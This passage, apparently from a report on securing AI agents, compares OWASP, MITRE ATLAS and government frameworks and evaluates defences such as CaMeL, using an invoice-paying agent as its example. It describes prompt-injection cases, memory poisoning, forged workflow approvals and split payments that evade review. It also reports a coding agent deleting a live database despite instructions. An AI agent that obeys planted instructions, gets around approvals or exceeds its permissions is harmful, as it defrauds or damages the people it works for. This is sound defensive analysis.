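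Suppose one agent matches invoices and another pays them. If somebody changes "$4,200" to "$42,000" in a message between the two, the weakness is in their communication. A failure can also cascade without an attacker, as when the first agent misreads the currency and the paying agent, the bookkeeping agent and the cash forecast all use its figure.

The third list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, is older, and OWASP published its current edition in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, OWASP now applies the LLM list when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list when the model uses tools and memory and acts on other systems. A company that runs an invoice agent needs to use both lists.

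Prompt injection comes first on the LLM list, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. Unbounded consumption means a system doesn't adequately limit the computing or money a request can use.

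OWASP also arranges the ten risks in three rings, according to *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) from the Swiss security blog DCOD. The outer ring contains the entry points for an attack (prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data). The middle ring contains weaknesses that carry an attack further, including excessive agency and improper output handling. The inner ring contains the final harms (leaked information, exhausted resources and misinformation). EchoLeak went through all three rings. The email injected instructions, the browser automatically loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and the image request leaked the data.

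### How the 2026 list combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to the security vendor ReversingLabs, automated classifiers then identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. OWASP still gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying they chose this split because one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

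The vote and the data disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation:

| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote and the incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first; incidents alone would have left it out of the ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | They agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both supported the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom, incidents near the top |

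OWASP argues that the low count of reported prompt injection incidents understates the risk because of a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection and fewer clean exploits therefore reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the passage.

Advait Patel, who created a security tool within OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. He also thinks the low count shows that defences are working. But injection may have come first because it is the best-known danger, and it may so far have done less damage than experts fear.

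Both readings predict a low count, so the incident data can't show which is right. That would take figures on how many attacks companies blocked and how much harm the rest did. The tests described earlier don't clearly support OWASP's explanation, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tried. Attackers may have found easier methods, such as stealing tokens. Labelling could also lower the count. If a classifier gave each record a single main label, it could file an attack like EchoLeak under information disclosure, and the injection that caused the leak would not be counted.

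The weighting alone may not explain why injection stayed first. Suppose each entry earned ten points for first place, nine for second and so on, with none for a place outside the ten. Prompt injection would score

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5.

If sensitive information disclosure came second in both the vote and the data, it would score 9 and take first place. OWASP therefore probably used a scale that gave more weight to the vote, or let its explanation, the defence effect, influence the final order. Invicti suggests the latter by calling the defence effect the main reason that injection kept its place.

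The rise of excessive agency has more support, because the incidents are consistent with the votes. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes it. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs plenty of freedom to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it would make it less secure. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt than add more approvals and gates. This may suit mistakes that an agent can undo, such as a faulty draft, but it is a poor plan for a payment to a thief, because the money may be gone before the system adapts.

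The project leads' advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage a fooled model can do. OWASP has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) describes as a step towards enforcing limits while an agent runs.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out), and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as prompt injection. The entries come from observed attacks and researchers' demonstrations. MITRE does not rank the entries, and it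 revises ATLAS continually.

In these terms, the EchoLeak email gave the attacker initial access. Its wording, addressed to a human reader, evaded a defence, Copilot's search collected the sensitive item, and the image request exfiltrated it. A security team can look for a missing control at each of these four steps. The OWASP labels "prompt injection" and "sensitive information disclosure" describe the start and end of the attack but leave out the order of events between them.

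An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its ten entries to nine other schemes, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and the agentic list. Invicti considers this the most immediately useful structural change for people who have to fit AI risks into an existing compliance programme. The mapping helps a team find related entries, but matched entries aren't necessarily equivalent, because a weakness is different from an attacker's technique.

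### The joint guidance of five governments

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies (two American, and one each from Canada, New Zealand and Britain) published the guidance on agents cited in earlier sections. They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

| Group | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, stolen or shared identities | An attacker takes over a procurement agent's powers through a minor tool |
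| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, poor separation | A support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up |
| Behaviour | Misread goals, loopholes, deception, manipulation | An agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall logs because a user asked |
| Structural | Faults and attacks that spread between connected parts | Overloaded agents pass on false results and pick a malicious tool |
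| Accountability | Opaque decisions and scattered records | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

The agencies classify the procurement scenario as a privilege risk, but it would fit almost any category in the table. Reviewing permissions only at deployment was a design fault. The problem was also structural, because other agents had come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. The audit logs named only the trusted agent, which made accountability harder. If a company responded only by reducing the agent's permissions, the other agents would still accept its output unchecked and the logs would still be misleading.

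The support scenario shows how an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. A company adds another firm's scheduling component to an agent that sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts. It doesn't review the component thoroughly, and it grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps using the permission decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker can call account-management functions for which the company should have checked permission on every request. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents, which run in the same poorly separated environment.

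The same thing can happen to the invoice agent without an intruder. Suppose the harness checks at nine o'clock that the finance manager is allowed to approve payments, and she moves to another department at noon. If the harness relies on the morning's check, it will still accept her approvals after she moves. Checking again at the moment of payment, as in the section on LangGraph, would prevent this.

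The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent as described here. An agent that matched invoices to orders and prepared payments for a clerk would come closer to complying, although the suppliers' contracts in its mailbox are probably sensitive. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since eliminating the task may be safer.

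Much of the same guidance covers higher-risk tasks. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend human approval on top of agreement between several agents. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for minor tasks from moving on to riskier ones. The agencies seem to expect companies to go further than the guidance advises, and the 1Password survey suggests that many already have. The advice is a reasonable starting point for a company that hasn't yet built limits outside the model, given how often determined attackers still succeed against current models, but it is harder to justify for one whose payments service already refuses every payment without a matching order.

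The agencies advise companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline. They refer readers to OWASP's project and ATLAS for threat modelling.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reports a similar view from outside government. It summarises what people told CAISI, the American AI standards centre, about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The document records the opinions of those who chose to reply, so it is better evidence of what people in the field want than of how large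 the risks are.

### The earlier cases under each scheme

Short definitions leave room for argument about real incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by specifying the minimum evidence for each agentic entry. An incident counts as tool misuse only if the agent stayed within its granted privileges, and it falls under inter-agent communication only if somebody interfered with a message in transit. Unexpected code execution includes unsafe loading of stored data, which was the flaw in LangGraph. The rogue agents entry also covers agents that attackers operate themselves.

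The table classifies the cases from earlier sections using these rules and the other schemes' definitions. The assignments are unofficial, and several are open to dispute. A dash means no entry clearly fits.

| Case | Agentic list | LLM list | API list | ATLAS tactics | Government groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Goal hijack | Prompt injection, output handling, information disclosure | – | Initial access, exfiltration | Behaviour |
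| ShadowLeak | Goal hijack, tool misuse | Prompt injection, information disclosure | – | Initial access, exfiltration | Behaviour |
| Salesloft Drift | Privilege abuse, supply chain | Supply chain | – | Credential access, exfiltration | Privilege, structural |
| Secret found by an attacker's agent | Privilege abuse, rogue agents | – | – | – | – |
| ServiceNow impersonation | Privilege abuse | Excessive agency | Broken authentication | Initial access, privilege escalation | Privilege, design |
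| ServiceNow ticket | Goal hijack, privilege abuse, cascading failures | Prompt injection, excessive agency, information disclosure | – | Privilege escalation | Privilege, behaviour, structural |
| GitHub MCP leak | Goal hijack, tool misuse | Prompt injection, excessive agency, information disclosure | – | Initial access, exfiltration | Privilege, behaviour |
| postmark-mcp | Supply chain | Supply chain, information disclosure | – | Initial access, exfiltration | Structural |
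| Shared secrets file | Tool misuse | Information disclosure | – | – | Privilege |
| Gym booking | Privilege abuse, rogue agents | Excessive agency | Broken object level authorisation | – | Behaviour |
| Medicare portal | Rogue agents | Excessive agency | Broken authentication | – | Behaviour |
| PixelLeak screenshots | Tool misuse, cascading failures | Information disclosure, excessive agency | – | – | Behaviour |
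| Subscription renewal | Tool misuse | Excessive agency | – | – | Behaviour |
| LangGraph flaws | Code execution | Supply chain | – | Execution | Structural |
| Edited checkpoint | Memory poisoning | – | – | Impact | Design |

The Confluence case is missing because an employee proposed the workaround and it probably broke no access rule.

The ServiceNow ticket attack has the most labels because several things went wrong in sequence. A stranger's text redirected the first agent, the platform let that agent use an administrator's rights for the stranger, and the agent recruited a second one with the same rights. The attack doesn't meet the registry's rule for inter-agent communication, because nobody altered the message between the agents. A looser reading of "manipulating" messages would include it, since the first agent passed on a request that the attacker had written.

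Other labels depend on point of view. The Drift theft was an abuse of stored credentials for Salesloft, but a supply chain failure for a customer whose own systems were sound. In the gym case, the software's maker should read the API list, and Andrew, who ran the agent, should read the agentic list.

The edited checkpoint fits the category of memory poisoning only loosely. The registry's rule covers stored context that affects later tool use, which includes a changed "approved" field. But Microsoft's definition refers to biasing the agent's future reasoning and actions, and a model may not reason about that field at all. The next section returns to this gap.

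A company that counts incidents by risk label will therefore count some of them several times, and two companies may count the same incident differently. Companies can avoid this by recording the steps of each incident and the control that would have stopped each step. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the GitHub leak, whether the incident was logged as goal hijack or tool misuse.

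### What 487 recorded incidents can show

The Agent Incident Registry also has the largest set of incidents sorted by the agentic list. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability databases to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records up to 5 September 2026, each with a supporting source and a quotation from it. The agentic list covered 451 of them. The other 36 were mostly failures of machines such as self-driving vehicles, whose software perceives and plans without a language model.

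The 451 records have 964 labels, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records (78%) have more than one, so the ticket attack is a stronger example of a common pattern. For 175 records, the labels came only from the registry's rules. One curator made or settled the original labels. A second person reviewed all of them but could see the curator's choices, so the registry has no measure of how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the labels to estimate how common each risk is.

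The records are more informative about how incidents become public:

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Flaw reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

EchoLeak counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Overall, 38% of the records involved real harm, but that figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. Another 200 published demonstrations would have lowered it to about 27% without making any agent safer.

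A few prolific publishers also have a large influence on the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the research site Embrace The Red removes 75 of these records, none of which involved real harm, and raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Failures also get published far more readily than controls that worked, and 390 of the 487 records lack information on whether a control held. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

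The same 336 records can't show whether greater autonomy is more dangerous. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different kinds of records. Most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers reported, while over half of the records on autonomous systems are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares with real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

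The registry is more useful for finding what a security test omits. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. All of the attacks rely on instructions planted in a tool's response. An agent could resist them all and still delete a live database during a code freeze, as a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly did in July 2025 after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

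## What the classifications leave out

The edited checkpoint, in which somebody sets the "approved" field to "yes" in a payment's saved record, fitted its label worse than any other case in the previous section's table. OWASP's nearest agentic entry is memory and context poisoning, but the model may never read the changed field. The wording of the entries supports a narrower conclusion than that the frameworks have no proper place for the integrity of workflow state.

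### The case for a missing category

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) concerns the information an agent relies on. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry describes the danger as attacker-controlled content that the system continues to trust. The essay's example is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in Claude Code. When a developer copied a project and let the agent install its missing packages, malicious content reached the agent's long-term memory, its hooks (scripts that run automatically during its work) and its system prompt, and could influence sessions in other projects. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary, lists other patterns, such as poisoned search databases and small falsehoods that gradually change what the agent has stored. All of these attacks do harm mainly through material that the model later reads.

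Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) concerns data sent between agents, whereas a harness saves a checkpoint to a database and later reads it back itself. Cascading failures (ASI08) concern how faults spread. A forged approval could start a cascade, but it does damage even without one.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has a similar emphasis. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry covers manipulation of the context that an agent's language model uses. According to the security vendor Zenity, which helped write these entries, one variant changes the model's memory for future chats and another plants instructions in a continuing thread. Neither variant covers the word "yes" in a database field.

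*Safe to Resume?* (August 2026) describes a case that is harder because nobody edits a record. The attack targets Hermes, an agent framework that takes a snapshot of the working files before it changes them. An attacker supplies a skill that steers the agent but can't alter the snapshots or the security checker. The agent removes malicious code from the files, runs the check and gets a pass. A rollback then restores the earlier files, including the malicious code, but the pass remains in a different part of the agent's state. The workflow treats the restored files as checked and releases them.

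Both records in this attack are genuine, and an integrity tag on each would pass verification, but combining them produces the error. OWASP's supply chain entry describes how the attacker got in, but removing the malicious skill would leave the rollback flaw in place. An ordinary rollback could also pair an invoice agent's old bank details with a recent "details verified" record.

### Existing names for the flaws

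Security engineers can reply that most of these weaknesses already have names. The LangGraph flaws were SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation when loading checkpoints. Both are covered by MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws much older than ATLAS. It also has entries for security-critical state that unauthorised people can change, as in the forged approval, and for programs that fail to enforce the order of steps in a workflow, as in the skipped order check. These entries describe both problems without referring to AI.

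MITRE's ATT&CK includes a technique called stored data manipulation, which Chen and colleagues use to classify attacks on an agent's own files. The smallest changes in their scheme include toggling a true-or-false value. An approval flag is one such value.

The agent frameworks also cover more than their headings suggest. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* includes disabling a setting that requires human oversight. This covers an attacker who switches off the 5,000-dollar approval rule, but not one who leaves the rule on and forges the approval, although the company loses the same money. According to Auth0's *how to fix five critical ai agent security risks*, OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse covers time-of-check/time-of-use flaws, in which something changes between a permission check and the action that relies on it. The ASI06 essay mentions "local state" among the things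 that agentic tools may trust too readily.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) adds a little with a longer taxonomy. It lists 112 detailed kinds of attack, including replay exploitation and tampering with an agent's profile. The table gives the nearest entry for each of the four changes to a saved payment from the section on LangGraph.

| Change to the saved state | Nearest entry in an agent framework | Fit |
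|---|---|---|
| "Approved" set to "yes" | Memory and context poisoning (OWASP) | Loose, because the model may never read the field |
| Old checkpoint put back, so the agent pays twice | Replay exploitation (Cisco) | Loose, because Cisco lists it under manipulation of protocols |
| Order check marked as finished before it has run | Memory and context poisoning (OWASP) | Loose, because code, not the model, skips the step |
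| Amount raised after the approval | Identity and privilege abuse (OWASP) | Fairly good, because the amount changes between check and payment |

These flaws have names, and at least one framework covers workflow state. But a security team that works only from the agent lists would mostly learn to control what enters an agent's memory. A content filter would let the word "yes" through, and none of these entries includes an instruction to check that a restored record is authentic, current and consistent with the other records restored with it.

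That omission matters because some agents don't perform even the simplest of these checks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined command-line agents and found that they reload the transcript without an integrity check when resuming a session. Anyone who can edit the saved file can insert a record that the model receives as a message from the user. The paper also compares agents with operating systems on 116 points and finds that agents have no equivalent for 65 of them, including six of the eight that concern persistent state.

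*ElephantAgent* (2026), a proposed defence, calls the missing property contextual state continuity and covers direct tampering, replayed messages and interrupted updates. The terminology is still unsettled. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists "workflow integrity loss" among its seven threats, but uses the term for an agent whose own actions turn an authorised business process into a different one. A company needs different controls for that threat because the agent's saved state may be accurate.

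### A comparison of 16 frameworks

OWASP's defenders can also cite *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), which scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the agentic list, came first with 65.3% coverage. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, an organisation with pending non-profit status, in response to a request for information from NIST.

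The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter description of how companies build multi-agent systems. A generative model then analyzed it and proposed about 1,700 threats, each with a reason it differed from known risks to single, stateless AI systems. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the results. The final list has 193 main threats, and each framework was scored on a three-point scale for each threat.

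Non-determinism was the lowest-scoring category, averaging 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. An agent may behave differently on the same input, so a passed test gives limited assurance. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues had expected an average of at least 2, and five of the threats were not addressed by any framework. OWASP led for the design phase, while a toolkit from the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, led for development and operation.

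The 65.3% needs some care. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category, which seems impossible if the leader covered about two thirds of everything. The likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum. OWASP's average would then be

0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96,

and a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP covers (1.96 − 1) / 2, or about 48%.

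Approval workflows appear among the threats, but several of those items concern the person who approves. An interface may describe a direct change to a production database as "Update customer record". Reviewers may get so many requests that they stop reading them. Some systems carry out an action if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit a request on Friday with a two-hour limit and have it take effect before Monday. A framework could score well on all of these without covering a forged approval in a database, so OWASP's first place is weak evidence that it protects workflow state.

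The threat list also contains overlapping items. Two of them describe tools that run invisibly when a user accepts an inline suggestion, so a framework that covers this problem may get credit twice. Because the list focuses on systems of several agents, it is a poor test for a single invoice agent. The scores measure what each document covers, and a company could follow the highest-scoring one and still be easy to attack. The comparison is useful for choosing which frameworks to read together, but small differences between scores mean little.

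### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

An agent can also do harm through a series of calls that are each allowed. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent tidy up purchase orders. The agent receives an invoice for $7,500, cancels the original order, creates two orders for $3,750 each and pays both. Each payment matches an unpaid order and is below the approval limit, so the manager never sees either. The company permitted every call but never authorised the agent to avoid her review. This is workflow integrity loss, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses the term.

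OWASP's entry on tool misuse includes harmful combinations of calls, but a general label can't show which combinations are harmful in a particular company. Listing them all isn't practical, because an agent with 20 tools can call three different ones in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences, not counting differences in the arguments. The company has to write rules about results instead, for example that no agent may edit the orders that authorise its own payments.

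### Attacks spread over many sessions

Other attacks are hard to detect because their steps are far apart in time. For example, a supplier's email in March mentions that a sister company will handle its billing from the summer, and the agent saves this as a note. In July, the sister company sends an invoice. The agent finds the note, treats the sender as known and pays. Each session looks ordinary on its own, so a monitor that examines one session at a time is unlikely to raise an alarm.

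Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that existing taxonomies hide attacks whose harm is delayed, because they sort threats by type and ignore time. The survey, which covers work up to April 2026, divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the supply of outside components, and governance. It adds four classes based on the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes.

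| Class | When the harm occurs | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | In the same model call | An email makes the agent request a false payment at once |
| T2 | Later in the same session | An instruction in the first invoice affects the tenth |
| T3 | In a later session, through stored memory | The March note leads to the July payment |
| T4 | At no fixed distance | A hidden trigger in the model's weights, or gradual drift with no planted content |

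Chu placed 116 papers on this grid of 28 cells. Some papers belong in more than one cell, which gives 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) fall in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest classes. Seven cells contain no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them.

Chu also finds that no benchmark in the survey tests T3 or T4 attacks. This seems too strong for T4, because the survey describes BackdoorLLM as a benchmark for hidden triggers in models and counts it in that class. The survey lists no benchmark for T3, a serious gap because one attack it covers, MINJA, planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. Companies can compare how often models obey a malicious email when they read it, but as of April 2026 had no standard way to compare how often a stored note misleads models months later.

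One person assigned all the papers to cells, and Chu doesn't claim any cell count is accurate to better than one paper. The search excluded most vendor advisories and conference talks, where evidence of long-running attacks on real companies might appear. The survey also says the neglected cells contain the most severe threats, but that is a judgement about what could happen, and the paper counts can't support it. The shortage of research on slow attacks seems real, but may partly reflect how recently agents acquired long-term memory.

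### Decisions corrupted by data the agent had to read

The third gap remains even if the agent makes only permitted calls and follows no planted instruction. Suppose the company asks its agent to recommend one of three quotes for office chairs. One supplier writes that purchasing managers widely regard its chairs as the best value on the market. The claim contains no instruction, but it leads the agent to rank that supplier first. The agent can't ignore the quotes, because they are the evidence for its decision.

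In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (May 2026), Qu, Xu and colleagues include this problem in a general definition of a secure agent. They argue that a secure agent should turn the user's request into actions that reflect what the user wanted, just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of source code. They derive four properties from two sources of trouble, untrusted data and untrusted tools. The last column of the table gives the nearest match in OWASP's lists.

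| Property | Requirement | Violation by the invoice agent | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | It obeys a payment request hidden in an email | Agent goal hijack |
| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only to permitted destinations | It quotes one supplier's contract in a reply to another | Sensitive information disclosure |
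| Judgment integrity | Hostile content doesn't distort the agent's decisions | It prefers a supplier because of empty praise | None close |
| Tool integrity | Each component does only what it declares | A currency converter also copies the supplier list | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |

Judgment integrity has a formal definition. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be added content that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. For every such *δ*, the agent must satisfy

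*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means that the attacker has added *δ* to the data. In other words, the praise must make no difference to the ranking.

Qu and colleagues address the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They agree that it is harder to formalise than the other properties, but argue that this is why it needs explicit treatment. Software can check a tool call's name and arguments against a policy, but a judgment has no such structure. Defining the property at least identifies a problem that current defences overlook.

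This answers only part of the objection, because the definition depends on knowing which content is irrelevant, and people can disagree about that. "Widely regarded as the best" is empty praise, but "98% of our deliveries arrive on time" is relevant if true, and the agent may be unable to check it. The definition works better as a test where the right answer is already known. A company could give the agent the same three quotes with and without the praise and compare how often each supplier wins, running each version many times because a model's answers vary.

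The other objection is that the four properties together are too strong for any practical system. Qu and colleagues accept that no current system meets them, and describe them as an ideal to measure against. They compare this to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which defines correctness for whole programs although its methods struggle with large ones. This reply is more convincing, since a standard can be useful before any system meets it. But the comparison is somewhat generous to their case, because the C language has a written standard that defines what a program should do, while a request like "recommend a supplier" leaves most of what the user wants unstated.

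They also assessed the designs of 11 defences and found none that fully enforced judgment integrity or tool integrity. Detectors of planted instructions got partial credit for protecting judgment because they may remove an explicit command, but a sentence of praise contains no command for them to remove.

Qu and colleagues mean their definition to cover the whole path from request to action. They argue that its four properties are jointly sufficient because at each step an agent can only reason, construct an action or execute one. The forged approval also lacks a clear place in this definition, because resuming from a forged checkpoint doesn't clearly belong to any of these. The payment tool works as declared, and the original request came from an authenticated user. Somebody with access to the database is outside their two sources of trouble, so this is more a limit of scope than a mistake.

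### What to expect of a top-ten list

OWASP's list of ten necessarily omits some risks. Chang and colleagues criticize its scope as "intentionally (and narrowly) limited" to the most prominent ones. Cisco, which sells security products, compared frameworks on seven dimensions of its own choosing, and gave its own framework a "yes" on all seven and no other framework more than one. Yet none of the 112 detailed attack types in Cisco's framework explicitly mentions a forged approval in saved workflow state. A longer catalogue still has gaps, and developers are less likely to read it.

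The evidence doesn't currently justify giving workflow state one of the ten places. Nobody has reported an attacker exploiting the LangGraph flaws, whereas stolen tokens exposed data at many companies. A catalogue such as ATLAS has more room, but it relies mainly on documented attacks, so it will tend to add attacks on workflow state only after somebody has carried out or demonstrated one.

A fairer criticism is that one label can cover problems that need different controls. Chu criticises the insecure plugins entry in an older edition of OWASP's LLM list for covering both the malicious postmark-mcp package and a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant. Checking where a package came from helps with the first, and isolating tool output helps with the second. OWASP has since dropped that entry, but memory and context poisoning (ASI06), on its agentic list, has the same problem. A false note about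 a supplier's bank calls for control over what the agent may store, while a forged approval calls for a payments service that checks directly with the approval system. OWASP could explain this difference in a sentence or two under ASI06, without adding an eleventh risk.

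## CaMeL and authenticated workflows: enforcing limits outside the model

A payments service that checks approvals directly with the approval system can refuse a forged one, whatever the agent's saved state contains. Two designs extend this idea to most of an agent's actions. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) limits how text from outsiders can affect a tool call. Authenticated Workflows (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) requires a signature and a policy check for every operation. Both assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, so they leave enforcement to ordinary software.

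### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL uses two language models, following an earlier proposal by Willison. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails or files that the program will fetch. The quarantined model reads the emails and files and returns values such as an amount or a date, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

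The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Before each call, it runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay the furniture supplier's invoice for order 5512. Before anything opens the supplier's email, the privileged model writes a program with five steps:

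1. Get purchase order 5512.
2. Get the supplier's record, which contains the bank account on file.
3. Fetch the supplier's latest email.
4. Have the quarantined model extract the invoice number from the email.
5. Pay the order's amount to the account on file, with the invoice number as the reference.

A thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contains a real invoice and a hidden instruction to replace the bank account on file with the thief's. An ordinary agent might follow that instruction and call the tool that edits supplier records. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model may be just as vulnerable to it, but the model can't call any tool and the program has no step that edits a record, so the most harm the model can do is return the wrong invoice number.

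The labels matter if the privileged model writes a worse program, for example one that takes the bank account from the email. The quarantined model then returns the thief's account number, and the program tries to pay it. A sensible payment policy would treat the possible arguments as follows:

| Value | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of $4,200 | Purchase order | Allowed |
| Invoice number | Email | Allowed, because it is only a reference |
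| Account on file | Supplier's record | Allowed |
| Account in the email | Email, through the quarantined model | Refused |

The readers label protects confidential data in a similar way. If the program fetched another supplier's contract and tried to quote it in a reply, the policy check would fail because the recipient is not one of the contract's permitted readers.

The example works because the manager named the order. If she had written "pay this morning's invoices", the agent would have had to get each order number from an email. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version of the labels, a value inherits the least trusted label of anything it depends on. An order the agent looked up using a number from an email would therefore count as untrusted, as would its amount and supplier. One of their sample rules forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data, so it would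 block payment of every genuine invoice that morning.

The company could make an exception for lookups in its own database. A supplier could then get the agent to pay a different open order by quoting its number, but the money would still go to an account on file. The exception seems reasonable, but someone has to think of it and work out what misuse it would allow.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in four settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. It records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and performed comparably on the tasks.

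Independent tests were less favourable. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, each with nine possible attacks. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But in the 48 runs without an attack, it completed the user's task only 18 times (37.5%), about half as often as with the policies off. They also cite a test by other researchers in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

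Garby and colleagues attribute the drop to CaMeL's policies, which they consider so strict that many tasks become impossible. They also have their own system to promote, Randori, which they report completes about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies. Some of their CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the security figures cover fewer runs than planned.

They also sorted the 144 task-attack combinations by how hard the attack is to stop. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file access that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so writing the program first is usually enough to defeat it. The labels and policies matter mainly for the other 47. In tests with one model, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 of these harder attacks even with policies off. Reporting one rate for all 144 combinations therefore makes the labels look more effective than the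 benchmark can show. Even stopping the attack in all 47 would be statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 7%.

The benchmark has a flaw that affects its usefulness scores. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instruction overwrites the bill, so no agent can finish the task, however well it resists the attack. The paper's results also show that filters can reduce usefulness as much as enforcement does. In runs under attack, adding a detector to GPT-4o cut the share of banking tasks completed from 78% to 34%.

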